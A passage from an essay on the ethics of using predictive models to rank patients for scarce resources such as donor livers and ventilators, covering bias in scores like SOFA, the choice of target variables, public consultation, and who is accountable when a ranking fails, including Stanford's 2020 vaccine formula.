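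The comparison with life expectancy won't persuade Harris, who also rejects priority for people who would live longer. It is a greater problem for anyone who wants to count years of life but not their quality, as the UK's benefit score does. They could answer that a year is the same length for everybody, whereas weighting years by quality requires someone to judge how good another person's life is. But a score that counts only years still disadvantages people whose disability shortens their lives.

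Harris and his critics also disagreed about what people would choose if they didn't know which patient they would be. He argued that random selection makes everyone eligible for survival, while selection by QALYs makes only some people eligible. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues, in *Another peep behind the veil*, reply that "a 100% chance of a 50% chance is still only a 50% chance." Someone who didn't know which of the two accident victims she was would have a 50% chance of living under either rule. She could expect 10 QALYs if doctors chose the patient who would gain more, compared with 8.5 if they tossed a coin. The reply works for people who don't know whether they will be disabled, but not for the paraplegic patient, who already knows.

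Harris's objection has also influenced policy. It became prominent in the United States after Oregon's attempts to use QALYs conflicted with rules against discrimination, according to *Bubbles under the wallpaper*. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* gives one definition of indirect discrimination, under which a policy discriminates if it harms a group out of proportion to the benefit it brings others. In the invented case, the 50 lose 60 years and the others gain 100. The total doesn't determine whether that loss is disproportionate, which is a moral judgement.

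Some apparent conflicts between benefit and equality come from poor predictions. Savulescu reports a study of major American children's heart centres, which put only 26 patients with Down's syndrome on their transplant lists between 1992 and 2020. Those patients did about as well as other children. Doctors may have chosen unusually healthy candidates, so the study doesn't show that every child with the syndrome would do equally well. But it suggests that turning some of them away might not save any life-years.

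### A score that misjudged Black patients

Ventilator rationing during the COVID-19 pandemic shows how a prediction error can disadvantage one group. Many American states' plans for rationing intensive care used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores each of six measures from 0 to 4 and adds the scores. A higher total means a lower predicted chance of survival, and under these plans it usually meant lower priority.

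Mikell, Savage Hoggard and Schmidt (2023), in *What Should Be Roles of Federal Clinician Governors in Motivating Equity*, review evidence that SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk of dying. In one study, Black patients in the highest-priority group (scores below 6) died less often than White patients in that group. When the researchers moved Black patients with scores of 6 to 8 into the group, the two death rates became similar. Some Black patients had therefore received lower priority than White patients with about the same risk.

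The evidence is less uniform than the review's conclusion suggests. Another study it cites found that Black patients' odds of dying were only 2% lower than those of White patients with the same score, and one found SOFA equally accurate across racial and ethnic groups. Most of the studies applied triage rules to hospital records, so they don't show how many people lost a ventilator because of the score. Still, a small error can determine whether a patient whose score is near a cut-off gets a ventilator.

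Part of the problem comes from creatinine, a blood measurement that also lowered women's priority under older versions of MELD. Black patients tend to have higher creatinine, which raises their SOFA score and lowers their priority, because triage favours those most likely to survive.

Even someone who cares only about saving the most lives should object to an error like this, because it sends ventilators to the wrong people. The problem is harder when the forecast is accurate. Suppose Black patients have a lower chance of survival because more of them have untreated high blood pressure or lung disease. Correcting the model would not help them, and a rule that gives priority to likely survivors would add to a disadvantage that began long before they reached hospital.

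Fairer allocation sometimes saves fewer lives, but not always. In a simulation that Mikell and colleagues describe, Black patients survived less often than average when ventilators were allocated by SOFA score alone. A lottery removed the differences between racial groups but saved the fewest lives of the four methods tested. Giving ventilators to the youngest first saved the most, and more Black patients survived than under the lottery, probably because Black patients with severe COVID-19 were younger on average. But this method disadvantaged older patients instead.

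Researchers have proposed removing creatinine from the score, setting aside some ventilators for disadvantaged areas, or using an index of social disadvantage to break ties. For scarce COVID-19 treatments, New York told doctors to count non-white race or Hispanic ethnicity as a risk factor, which led to a lawsuit. In *Can race-based rationing be fair?*, Lantos prefers measures of neighbourhood deprivation because race is an imperfect guide to individual risk. These measures are imperfect too, since a rich patient can live in a poor area.

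### Patients already on the list

Even people who think the number of lives saved matters usually make exceptions for promises. Taurek observes that they might let the owner of a drug save one person instead of five if he had already contracted to give it to that one. Transplant candidates have no such contract, but some have made choices that made sense only under the old rule.

A man near the top of the list might refuse a risky liver in March because he expects a better one soon. If the agency changes the rule in April and he drops 40 places, he is worse off than if he had never relied on the old ranking. Another man who drops 40 places but never refused an offer has a weaker complaint. His rank could have fallen at any time because sicker patients joined the list, and nobody had promised to preserve it.

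Protecting everyone who loses priority would mean keeping the old rule and forgoing 40 life-years a year in the invented case. The agency could instead protect only people who had acted on the old rule. If two of the ten patients who lose priority had turned down livers in this way, letting them keep their old priority would leave eight transfers and a gain of 32 life-years. Two other patients, who had also been waiting, would each lose the chance of 10 more years, so the agency should have evidence that the two men relied on the rule.

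Arguments based on what people would choose if they didn't know their own position also apply least to those already on the list, who know their diagnosis and often their rank. These arguments are much stronger for future patients, so the problem shrinks as current candidates get transplants, die or leave the list. It is a good reason to give those candidates advance notice and temporary protection, but not to keep a worse rule permanently.

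### Building fairness into the objective

Defenders of models reply to most of these objections that an agency need not maximise total life-years. It can set the model to give more weight to some patients' gains, or to limit what any group may lose. Savulescu describes one version of this idea, prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off. He thinks that utility and equality both matter, and that pursuing either alone leads to absurd results.

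For the 200 candidates, the agency could give extra weight to years lost by the 50. They lose 60 years while others gain 100, so the new rule stops looking better once each lost year counts for more than about 1.67 ordinary ones. Alternatively, the agency could forbid any change that takes more than 0.6 years from each member of a known group. The 50 could then lose at most 30 years, so only five of the ten transfers could go ahead, and the total would rise by 20 years instead of 40.

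This answers critics who say that a formula can't take fairness into account. A computer can follow such a limit more reliably than a committee can, and the agency can publish how many years of life are lost because of the limit. But anyone who prefers the limited version accepts the critics' main moral point, that a gain of 20 years can be better than a gain of 40 if it is more fairly shared. Counting years is then no longer enough to show that society does better, and supporters of the limited version have to defend a weight of 1.67 or a limit of 0.6 against people who would choose other numbers. Who should set those numbers is a separate question.

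Some objections also don't fit into an objective in this way. A programmer can add a rule that protects patients who relied on their old rank, but the rule is justified because the agency owes them something, not because the outcome is better. No weight will satisfy Taurek, who objects to comparing the totals at all.

### A better outcome and the right to decide

Even if everyone agrees that the new rule would produce a better outcome, that doesn't by itself give the agency the right to hand the decision to a model. A hospital clerk who secretly rearranged the waiting list to match the new rule would add the same 40 life-years, but she would have no right to do it.

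Taurek's example of a rescue ship helps explain why. He thinks a private owner may take his ship to whichever end of the island he likes, but a Coast Guard captain may not, because the ship belongs to everyone and each islander has an equal claim to its use. The captain can justify leaving some of them behind by citing a policy they accepted in advance. Parfit would add that saving more people is better in itself. Even so, a better outcome gives the captain a reason to choose a destination but doesn't give him the authority to set the ship's policy.

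Donated livers are more like the Coast Guard's ship than the private owner's, because people give them for the benefit of patients in general and every candidate has a claim to fair consideration. An agency that wants to delegate the ranking therefore has to show that it has the authority to choose the rule, that this authority extends to letting a model apply it, and that it can take the decision back if the model goes wrong. The forecast of 40 extra life-years is not evidence for any of these. Authority doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since a properly appointed committee can adopt a rule that leads to avoidable deaths.

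People can also judge whether a rule is good separately from whether it was adopted legitimately. A patient who thinks the old rule was fairer may still accept the new one as binding if a body with proper authority chose it openly. Another may agree that the model produces better results but object that nobody had the right to put it in charge, and more accurate predictions would not answer that objection.

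## Who decides what the model should aim at?

Before an agency can rank patients with a model, someone has to choose the target variable, the measurable outcome the model will predict. Statisticians often choose it on technical grounds, such as which records are complete. But this choice can determine who gets priority as firmly as an open vote on whether to favor the patients in greatest need or those who would benefit most.

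### When the target is not the aim

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra help. The model predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill she was. Black patients had less access to care, so a Black patient with the same predicted cost as a White patient was considerably sicker. The researchers calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

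Suppose two women have the same illnesses, and next year a hospital will spend $9,000 on one and $5,000 on the other, who lives far from a clinic and misses appointments. Even a model that forecasts both bills to the dollar will rank the second woman lower, so predicting cost more accurately would not help her. An insurer might find this model excellent for planning its budget, but it would be a failure in a programme meant for the sickest patients.

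*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a mismatch between the target and the "construct", the thing people care about. The paper found at least partial evidence of it in all eight prediction systems it examined, which ranged from bail decisions to life insurance. Sometimes nobody can measure the construct. Police records, for example, show arrests but not every crime. In other cases the developer and the public want different things, as when a police force wants to issue more speeding tickets and everyone else wants safer roads. The construct may also have several parts, of which the target captures only one.

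The UK's liver score counts only five years of survival, although its makers wanted to extend life in general. Narayanan and colleagues think people often miss mismatches like this because they look for unfairness in a model's inputs. Public material about the UK score prominently listed the facts it uses about donors and recipients, but what a model predicts often matters more for fairness than its inputs. If the agency deleted only age from the inputs, the score would still not count any years a 30-year-old gains after the fifth.

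### A standard nobody voted for

Narayanan and colleagues also object more broadly that predictive models bring in a utilitarian standard, the most good for the greatest number, because a computer can easily add up years of life but can't easily weigh other considerations, such as what patients deserve and what donors want. Some patients felt it was unfair to favour older people, whose liver disease more often came from drinking, over younger people who were born ill. Some donors would presumably prefer to help a person in their own community.

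No committee wants to decide how many points a patient should lose for past drinking, and any number it chose would meet fierce objections. A ranking by predicted survival seems to follow from the data, so officials can agree on it without a long argument. Narayanan and colleagues don't reject utilitarian allocation outright, but they think it was adopted for convenience when the choice should have been made democratically.

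A rule can use predictions without being utilitarian. MELD predicts deaths, and American hospitals use it to treat the sickest first. An agency can also limit how much any group may lose, and Narayanan and colleagues themselves suggest adjusting the UK model until the ages of recipients fit society's ideals. Their objection is more convincing as a warning that officials may overlook some aims, because they will be tempted to choose the one for which they already have data.

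The public did not vote on the older standards either. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that individual doctors used to decide without much formal reasoning or accountability. A surgeon could favour patients who had never drunk alcohol without disclosing this or how much it counted. Narayanan and colleagues also acknowledge that automation has forced agencies to state their criteria, which lets people debate them. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues suggest using a model for this purpose even where a committee still makes the decision. If the model's recommendation differs from the committee's and its weights are visible, the members have a reason to examine the weights they use themselves.

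The UK's experience partly supports this reply. In 2015 a patient group was able to object to the five-year limit because the developers had written it down, and it could not have objected so precisely to doctors' unwritten preferences. But the scheme still began in 2018 with the limit in place.

Wang and colleagues, who include the same four researchers as the essay on the UK score, also object that predictive systems move authority from public representatives to technical staff, and that agencies which buy such systems often hand over policy decisions without realising it. The UK's health service developed its own liver score, so no private company took over the decision, but the choice of data still affected whose years of life counted.

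They conclude that developers should have to justify any such system before using it, especially when a public body makes a grave decision and people can't go elsewhere, as in liver allocation. They ask for less justification when a system hands out opportunities than when it imposes burdens such as detention. A liver is an opportunity in this sense, but a patient who doesn't get one may die.

### Experts, officials and simple categories

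Agencies usually leave the objective to a committee of experts. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, bioethicists helped shape plans for rationing ventilators, and some of these plans scored patients by their likelihood of recovery. Conley and Davis (2022), in *Can Bioethics Guide Governance in Public Health Emergencies?*, report that hospitals rarely if ever used the recommended plans, and that the public response was overwhelmingly negative once people learned of the bioethicists' influence. Conley and Davis think the public was right, and that democratically accountable officials should make such decisions and consult experts only for "basic medical information".

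The objective would have more authority if officials chose it rather than ethicists, because voters can remove officials. But it is hard to separate basic medical information from moral choices. If an official asks how long patients survive and receives a table of five-year survival rates, a statistician has chosen the time horizon for her. That choice is part of the moral decision, and she has to know this to make the decision herself.

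Officials had a mixed record with scarce vaccines. According to Conley and Davis, West Virginia simply vaccinated the elderly first, which worked well early on, while New York and North Carolina adopted complex schemes that favoured people with medical connections, political influence or good internet access.

Wang and colleagues view the American vaccine categories more favourably. They point out that officials could put health workers near the front partly as a reward for the risks they had taken, which a ranking by predicted deaths would not allow. Ordinary people could understand the categories, argue about them, and work out roughly when their turn would come. Wang and colleagues accept that well-organised groups can win places for themselves in such a system.

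Categories work less well for livers. The vaccine shortage ended, so being in a later category mostly meant a longer wait. With livers, there might be 200 people in the top category and one organ, and the agency would still have to choose among them. Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries for some scarce resources, in which officials draw at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Such a lottery avoids ranking those people by outcomes that no one can predict well, but it also discards any useful information in the predictions.

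### The kidney rule that took a decade

American officials once considered allocating kidneys by a score called Life Years from Transplant (LYFT), which favoured the patients predicted to gain the most years of life from a kidney. The proposal failed during the long public process that David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code*. Wang and colleagues, citing his book, give two of the reasons.

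One complaint was about accuracy. LYFT had an AUC of 0.68, which means that for two patients who lived for different lengths of time, the score would wrongly predict a shorter life for the longer-lived one in 32% of cases. The American heart models are about as accurate, so a proposal to allocate hearts by predicted benefit could face the same complaint. Low accuracy isn't a decisive reason to prefer a queue, since waiting time may be an even worse predictor of who will benefit. But a queue doesn't depend on predicting how long anyone will live, and a patient may find it easier to accept losing an organ to someone who has waited longer than losing it because of a mistaken forecast.

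The other reason was that LYFT gave patients less incentive to look after their kidneys, because someone whose kidneys failed at a younger age would be more likely to get a transplant. This reason seems weaker, since few people would choose to need dialysis sooner to improve their place on a list.

The rule that officials eventually adopted took effect in December 2014 and was a compromise between objectives. It used predicted survival mainly for the best fifth of kidneys, which were offered first to the fifth of candidates with the longest predicted survival. For everyone else, it relied heavily on waiting time.

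Narayanan and colleagues credit the process with finding flaws that developers had not anticipated and with making the final rule more legitimate. The process has a better claim to authority than an opinion poll, because opponents could hear the reasons and answer them before a body with the power to decide made its decision. That claim is still imperfect, because people too ill to attend a meeting have less influence than those who can, and future patients have none. Narayanan and colleagues also think consulting people about one rule doesn't replace a wider debate about whether medicine should maximise life-years at all.

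### Learning weights from people's choices

Researchers have looked for a faster way to consult the public. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors, and a computer program finds the swaps. In *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, Freedman and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between two imaginary patients at a time, used the answers to estimate how much weight each type of patient should get, and put those weights into the program.

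A common way to turn such choices into weights is to assume that

probability of choosing A over B = *w*(A) / (*w*(A) + *w*(B))

where *w* is a patient's weight. If 80 people in 100 choose A, then A's weight is four times B's.

These weights measure how many people agree, not how strong their reasons are. If all 100 people favored a 40-year-old over a 41-year-old but considered the difference trivial, the formula would still make the younger patient's weight as large as the program allows. If they split evenly over whether past drinking should count, heavy drinkers and abstainers would get equal weights, even if one side had a much better argument.

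People's answers also depend on what information they are shown. In online experiments where people compared two candidates for a kidney, adding a predicted chance of survival changed how much weight they gave the other facts, even when both candidates had the same predicted chance. People also relied more on a prediction when the researchers said it came from AI than when they said it came from a doctor. Whoever designs the questions can therefore influence the learned weights, perhaps without meaning to. An agency could reasonably use those weights to find out what the public thinks, but it would still have to decide whether to follow them.

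Another short cut would be to ask a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose between transplant patients. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues note that it could use either weights that people give it or past decisions, and say this would need much more rigorous testing. But testing would not give the model the authority to choose. Without weights or past decisions to follow, it would rank patients according to its training, and nobody could say whose values that training reflected. Even if its rankings closely matched the public's, that would show only that it had predicted popular opinion correctly.

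### Testing public opinion against moral theory

Savulescu proposes a method that treats public opinion as evidence to examine. He calls it collective reflective equilibrium, after a method Rawls developed in the 1950s. Researchers first use surveys, interviews or citizens' juries to find out what people think about particular cases. They then apply several moral theories to the same cases. Where theory and opinion conflict, they revise one or the other until the two fit as well as possible.

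Priority for the young shows how a public preference could be backed by a reason. Savulescu's surveys found that people would rather save a younger patient than an older one, even if both would live equally long afterwards. Suppose a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old would each gain 20 years. Utilitarianism treats them alike, and so does Harris's "fair innings" view, which gives equal priority to everyone under about 70. Savulescu supports the popular preference with the usual argument that the young have had less life, which others can examine and reject.

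Savulescu and the philosopher Dominic Wilkinson designed a similar procedure for allocating ventilators. Its compulsory first step is to compare how much a ventilator would raise each patient's chance of survival and how long each would need it. If all the patients would die without a ventilator, treating ten who have an 80% chance of surviving with one saves about eight, while treating ten who have a 20% chance saves about two. Each machine can also treat three times as many patients who need it for two weeks as patients who need it for six. A society could then add other steps, such as a lottery or priority for the young. Savulescu says that he and Wilkinson did not try to reconcile theory with public values when they designed the procedure, so it illustrates the approach but is not a product of the full method.

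Harris called it outrageous that sampled preferences might decide who is "spared", and thinks moral theory should settle such questions. Savulescu agrees that a preference needs a justification, but replies that philosophers have no agreed theory to use instead of preferences.

In Savulescu's own surveys, people preferred to save the young, those likely to survive, and patients without disabilities. An agency that simply followed its poll would adopt all three preferences. Savulescu would instead ask whether the preference for patients without disabilities survives criticism, and he thinks there is a strong argument for giving blind, deaf and paralysed patients equal consideration.

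This gives the results more authority than popularity alone would, but much depends on who does the revising. Savulescu admits that it isn't clear whether to revise the theory or the intuition when they conflict, or what should count as public values. Preferences also differ between countries. People in East Asian societies, for example, don't show the same preference for saving the young. If a group of philosophers settles these questions, experts are still making the decision, using the public's views as evidence.

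### What 172 people can tell an agency

The survey by Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues is the most direct evidence of British opinion on using AI in liver allocation. In it, 69.2% of respondents accepted this use, and 84.3% accepted AI in medicine in general.

| Statement or question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI would be more consistent than people | 89% |
| AI would be less biased than people | 82.0% |
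| AI would be less likely to consider the nuances of a case | 73.3% |
| AI would dehumanise healthcare | 61.6% |
| Would be less likely to donate organs if AI allocated livers | 10.5% |
| AI should learn from past human decisions | 40.7% |
| AI should follow objectives that people program into it | 34.9% |

Many people evidently accepted AI even though they expected it to make healthcare less humane. Of the concerns the researchers measured, this one best predicted whether someone would find AI unacceptable.

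The 10.5% are a small group, but they matter because a drop in donations could offset a new rule's benefits. If the rule cut the supply of livers by 10%, it would have to gain about 11% more life-years from each one to keep the total the same. The researchers warn that they don't know whether these people would have donated anyway.

Most survey respondents wanted priority for patients who were more urgent, more likely to survive, younger, or likely to gain more years of life. They also thought quality of life, drinking, and whether a patient would take her medication should count. So there is some public support for maximising life-years, which weakens the claim that this standard is alien to the public. There is also support for considerations that the UK score leaves out. Respondents weren't asked how to weigh these factors against each other.

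Most respondents also thought that being female should make no difference. Taken literally, this would count against the extra points that MELD 3.0 gives women. But those points mainly correct a forecasting error, and respondents might well have answered differently if this had been explained to them.

A sample of this size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the majority in favour. The wording is a bigger concern, because the researchers deliberately asked about AI without offering a human alternative, which they acknowledge may have produced more favourable answers. Earlier research found that people generally prefer a human to make medical decisions when given the choice.

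They suggest that their findings, if confirmed, would give AI "democratic legitimacy" in liver allocation. That seems too strong, because respondents did not choose an objective, hear from the patients who would be worse off under it, or give anyone the power to adopt it. A larger survey could still show that the public would tolerate a model, which any agency should want to know before it starts.

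### Conditions for a fair procedure

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin start from the fact that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about who should come first. They therefore ask what would make a decision fair to people who disagree with it. Their answer, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions, which Heinrichs (2023) sets out in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*:

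- the organisation must publish its decisions and the reasons for them;
- the reasons must be ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms that everyone can justify to one another, would accept as relevant;
- people must be able to challenge decisions, and the organisation must be able to revise them when new evidence or arguments appear;
- voluntary or public regulation must make sure that the other three conditions hold.

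A rule's popularity does not determine whether it meets these conditions. Even if most people would rather save a patient without a disability, the organisation still needs a reason other than that preference, and it must be one that a disabled patient could recognise as relevant.

Critics have focused on the second condition. Heinrichs describes Alex Friedman's objection that people who accept the same reasons, such as need and efficiency, may still disagree just as deeply about how much weight each deserves, and even about which disagreements are reasonable. Gabriele Badano objects that the condition allows cost-effectiveness, which starts from totals rather than individual people's interests. He would replace the condition with a stricter, contractualist test.

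Heinrichs thinks research on algorithms has exposed a more serious problem, which is that an organisation can leave a fact out of its rule and still get much the same result as if it had included it. His example is an American kidney policy that aimed to gain as many quality-adjusted life-years as possible from each organ. Kidneys last longer when the tissue of donor and recipient matches, tissue types differ between populations, and most donors were White. People of colour therefore received fewer transplants, although the rule did not include race and every reason behind it was medical.

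A later policy gave less weight to tissue matching. It narrowed the gap in transplants, but at some cost in years of healthy life.

Heinrichs concludes that checking the reasons is not enough, and that the second condition should also require organisations to measure how a proposed rule would affect different groups. Machine learning can help with this even where it shouldn't make the decision. The model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was a bad way to choose patients for extra help, but examining it revealed how unequal past spending had been. Heinrichs also discusses Pak-Hang Wong's proposal that organisations tell the public, in plain language, which groups an algorithm will affect and how.

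An agency that followed this advice would have run the UK liver simulations separately for each age group before 2018. It could then have told patients that a 30-year-old would usually have to be much sicker than a 65-year-old to be offered the same liver. Fair-minded people might still have accepted this difference, but they would have known about it.

Someone still has to choose which groups to measure. Age and sex are in every record, whereas a rare disease may affect too few people for a simulation to show a reliable difference. Heinrichs adds that researchers have often designed measures without involving the groups they measure, and thinks those groups should take part in the design. He also accepts that measurement can't show which differences are unjust. With the kidneys, it could show how many years of life would be lost by relaxing the tissue match, but not whether the country should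 relax it.

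## Who is accountable when a model's ranking costs a patient her chance?

A body authorized to choose an allocation rule can still choose a faulty one or apply a sound one incorrectly. Suppose a data error takes 200 days off a woman's benefit score. For eight months, livers go to people she should have outranked, and then she becomes too ill for a transplant. Her family may want someone to explain why she never got an offer, someone to correct the fault before it harms anyone else, and someone to take the blame or pay compensation. Accountability includes all of these duties, but a person can owe one without owing the others.

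*It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but he still owes the family an apology and an account of what happened. Giubilini takes his explanation from Maximilian Kiener, who holds that people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to prevent it. On this view, someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it owes no explanation, because people have no duty to guard against hidden vases. A transplant agency is in the driver's position because its ranking helps to determine who dies and it has a duty to protect patients.

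### Doctor, committee or model

A model may weaken one of these duties and strengthen another, depending on what it replaces.

| | Doctor's choice | Committee's points formula | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | The doctor can give reasons, but nobody can check that they were the real ones | The committee can show the points and defend each of them | The agency can defend its choice of target and data; it can show what each factor contributes in a regression, but usually not in a neural network |
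| Correcting mistakes | The doctor can change her mind the same day, but a pattern across many doctors is hard to see | The committee can change the points at its next meeting | Statisticians may need months to find and repair a fault, but the repair reaches every hospital |
| Bearing blame or liability | Falls on one doctor or her hospital | Members share it | Developers, the agency and hospitals may each point to the others |

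The reasons for a ranking are hardest to recover when a neural network produced it. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy*, argue that people need to retrace the steps behind a decision to work out who is responsible for it, and that this matters most when a patient may die because someone else got the resource. They note that statisticians can still work out how much each factor counts in the UK's benefit score.

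Giubilini reports the argument that doctors, too, may not know how they reached a judgement or may have an unconscious bias, and that people still hold them responsible. But a family can question a doctor about her choice and judge her answers. Nobody can question a network in the same way, so its owners have to be able to answer for its rankings.

Committees can also leave nobody clearly responsible. Suppose three doctors must decide whether a patient may join the waiting list. She must be likely both to survive the operation and to take her medication. One doctor thinks she meets both conditions, another doubts only that she would take the medication, and the third doubts only that she would survive. Two of the three vote to keep her off the list, even though a majority thinks she meets each condition. Her family can't find a reason for the refusal that most of the committee accepted.

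*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a proof by Braham and van Hees that a procedure for making group decisions can avoid both gaps in responsibility and what they call its fragmentation only if one person dictates the result. Few people would want one person to have that power over who gets a liver, so some blurring of blame comes with deciding in groups, whether or not they use a model.

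### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create a problem that ordinary machines don't. He starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do. A man who burns down his house with a candle that works normally is responsible because he knew how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

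A learning machine breaks this arrangement because it changes its own rules while in use. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually minimise waiting times overall, but could not have predicted that particular wait. Applied to transplants, the argument is:

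1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if she could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Nobody foresaw or controlled the particular output that cost this patient a liver.
3. A machine can't bear blame.
4. So nobody is to blame.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes how Robert Sparrow later applied the argument to autonomous weapons and how Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished four kinds of responsibility gap. They separate culpability from public accountability, so an agency might have nobody to blame for a patient's death and still owe the public an explanation.

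The argument doesn't fit existing liver scores well. The UK's score stays the same until the agency changes it, and anyone with the formula can calculate a patient's score in advance. *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare* notes that people call linear regressions "white boxes", in contrast to the black boxes of deep learning. Even with a neural network, an agency can fix the weights, run the network on 10,000 past patients and see which groups move down the list. It can foresee that pattern even though it may not be able to explain one patient's score. Only a network that keeps retraining itself on new patients comes close to Matthias's lift, and an agency can decide not to use one.

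The word "particular" also makes the argument excuse too many people. Nobody who wrote the MELD formula foresaw that a certain woman would rank fourteenth on a given day. If that excused them, nobody could be blamed for the results of any general rule, including a committee's table of points. It is fairer to ask whether the people who adopted the rule could have foreseen the kind of harm it did. The developers of the UK score could have found out before 2018 that it would rank younger adults low.

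Daniel Tigard, whose reply Giubilini describes, denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that whoever decides to use an opaque tool should take its opacity into account and is answerable for that decision. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap a mirage, on the grounds that software cannot bear responsibility, so its designers, the organisations that deploy it and the people who operate it all keep theirs.

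This shows who has to answer, but not that someone is always to blame. A patient may die because of a rare error even if everyone involved worked carefully. Matthias himself would hold nobody responsible if a remotely controlled Mars vehicle fell into a hole because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and he would let society bear the cost. A transplant agency could treat some errors the same way and compensate the family without blaming anyone, but it would still have to explain and correct the error.

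Lang and colleagues object that defending the model because it does better than doctors on average takes for granted that average accuracy is the right standard, which it may not be. An agency might also have a duty to make sure that forecasts are reasonably accurate for every group of patients. If so, it could be to blame for a fault that harmed cancer patients even if total deaths fell.

Lang and colleagues want developers, health systems and doctors to share responsibility, but each may leave it to the others. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how organisations use disclaimers, terms of service and design choices to shift accountability to users or to the system. It quotes an engineering manager as saying "we cannot put an algorithm to jail".

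People can also blame the wrong person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) mentions Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator who takes too much of the blame because she is nearest to the machine. In liver allocation, this would be the doctor who tells a patient that there is still no offer but can't move the patient up the list. The public may also blame the machine rather than the people behind it. In one experiment the paper describes, participants judged the AI's conduct more wrong when its failure involved a moral violation, but not the conduct of the organisation, programmers or users.

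In all these disputes, a written rule has the advantage of leaving a record. If a doctor has quietly favoured patients she likes, an investigator has to infer this from hundreds of choices. With a formula and the patients' data, the investigator can recalculate every score. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, make a similar point about software that helps committees decide which researchers may use genetic data. Because the software interprets the terms of use uniformly, applicants can predict why a committee might refuse them and challenge a refusal. Being refused data is much less serious than being refused a liver, but a uniform record has the same benefit, as long as people can see it.

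### Stanford's vaccine formula

Stanford Medicine, a university hospital system in California, planned to give its first COVID-19 vaccinations on 18 December 2020. It used a formula to choose which staff would get its 5,000 doses. The formula selected only seven of about 1,300 residents and fellows, the doctors in training who were treating many of the COVID-19 patients. It also selected some senior doctors who were working from home.

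The formula gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). It was meant to favour staff older than 65 or younger than 25, and most residents are between those ages. It also gave credit for working in a department where many COVID-19 tests were positive, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group. Residents move between departments, so they had no assigned location and did not get this credit. A 29-year-old who spent her days putting breathing tubes into infected patients could therefore score lower than a 68-year-old who saw patients by video.

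Giving older staff priority was a value choice, and it makes sense if the aim is to prevent deaths, because older people are more likely to die if infected. Stanford's chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, told the newspaper that different weights would favour different groups. But no sensible aim explains why working in several dangerous departments should count for less than working in one.

*Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (BigDATAwire, 2020) reports that a manager at the hospital said at a protest by residents that "our algorithm" clearly hadn't worked. *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) compares this to blaming a hammer for missing the nail. People had written every instruction in the formula, which used no machine learning, and the software had followed them. Matthias's argument therefore can't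 excuse anyone at Stanford. The case shows that leaders can blame an algorithm even when it is simple enough for them to check.

A neurology resident quoted in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020) pointed out that people had reviewed the results several times. "The ones who ultimately approved the decisions are responsible," she wrote. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Ross and Brodwin that a simple test would have revealed the problem. Stanford could have asked staff to enter their job, age and level of training, then looked at who would get a dose.

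People disagree about what the leaders knew. According to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020), the chief residents wrote in a letter to leaders that they understood someone had found the error on Tuesday, three days before the vaccinations, and that leaders had decided not to revise the list. Sehgal told The Stanford Daily that the lists were meant for review, that people had mistaken them for final ones, and that corrections began on Thursday morning. He declined to say whether leaders had known earlier. Mary Leonard, the paediatrics chair, wrote that the formula put most residents among the first 10,000, and that leaders hadn't realised almost none would be among the first 5,000.

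Stanford did a poor job of explaining its vaccine allocation. A spokesperson declined to confirm how the formula worked, and several members of the vaccine committee declined interviews, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020). But on the day of the protest, leaders sent staff an apology, taking "complete responsibility" and admitting they should have acted faster.

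Stanford quickly dropped the formula and asked department heads to list the staff at highest risk. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had been vaccinated. A later scheme gave more weight to exposure at work, and Stanford set up a dashboard to show its progress.

Discretion did better than the formula here, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Department heads knew who was treating infected patients, and the people who lost out worked together and could compare their places on the list and protest outside the hospital. More vaccine was also due within days, so helping the residents delayed other staff only briefly. Liver patients rarely know one another, many are too ill to protest, and if one of them moves up the list, another may die.

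### The law in late 2026

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Such a decision can use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

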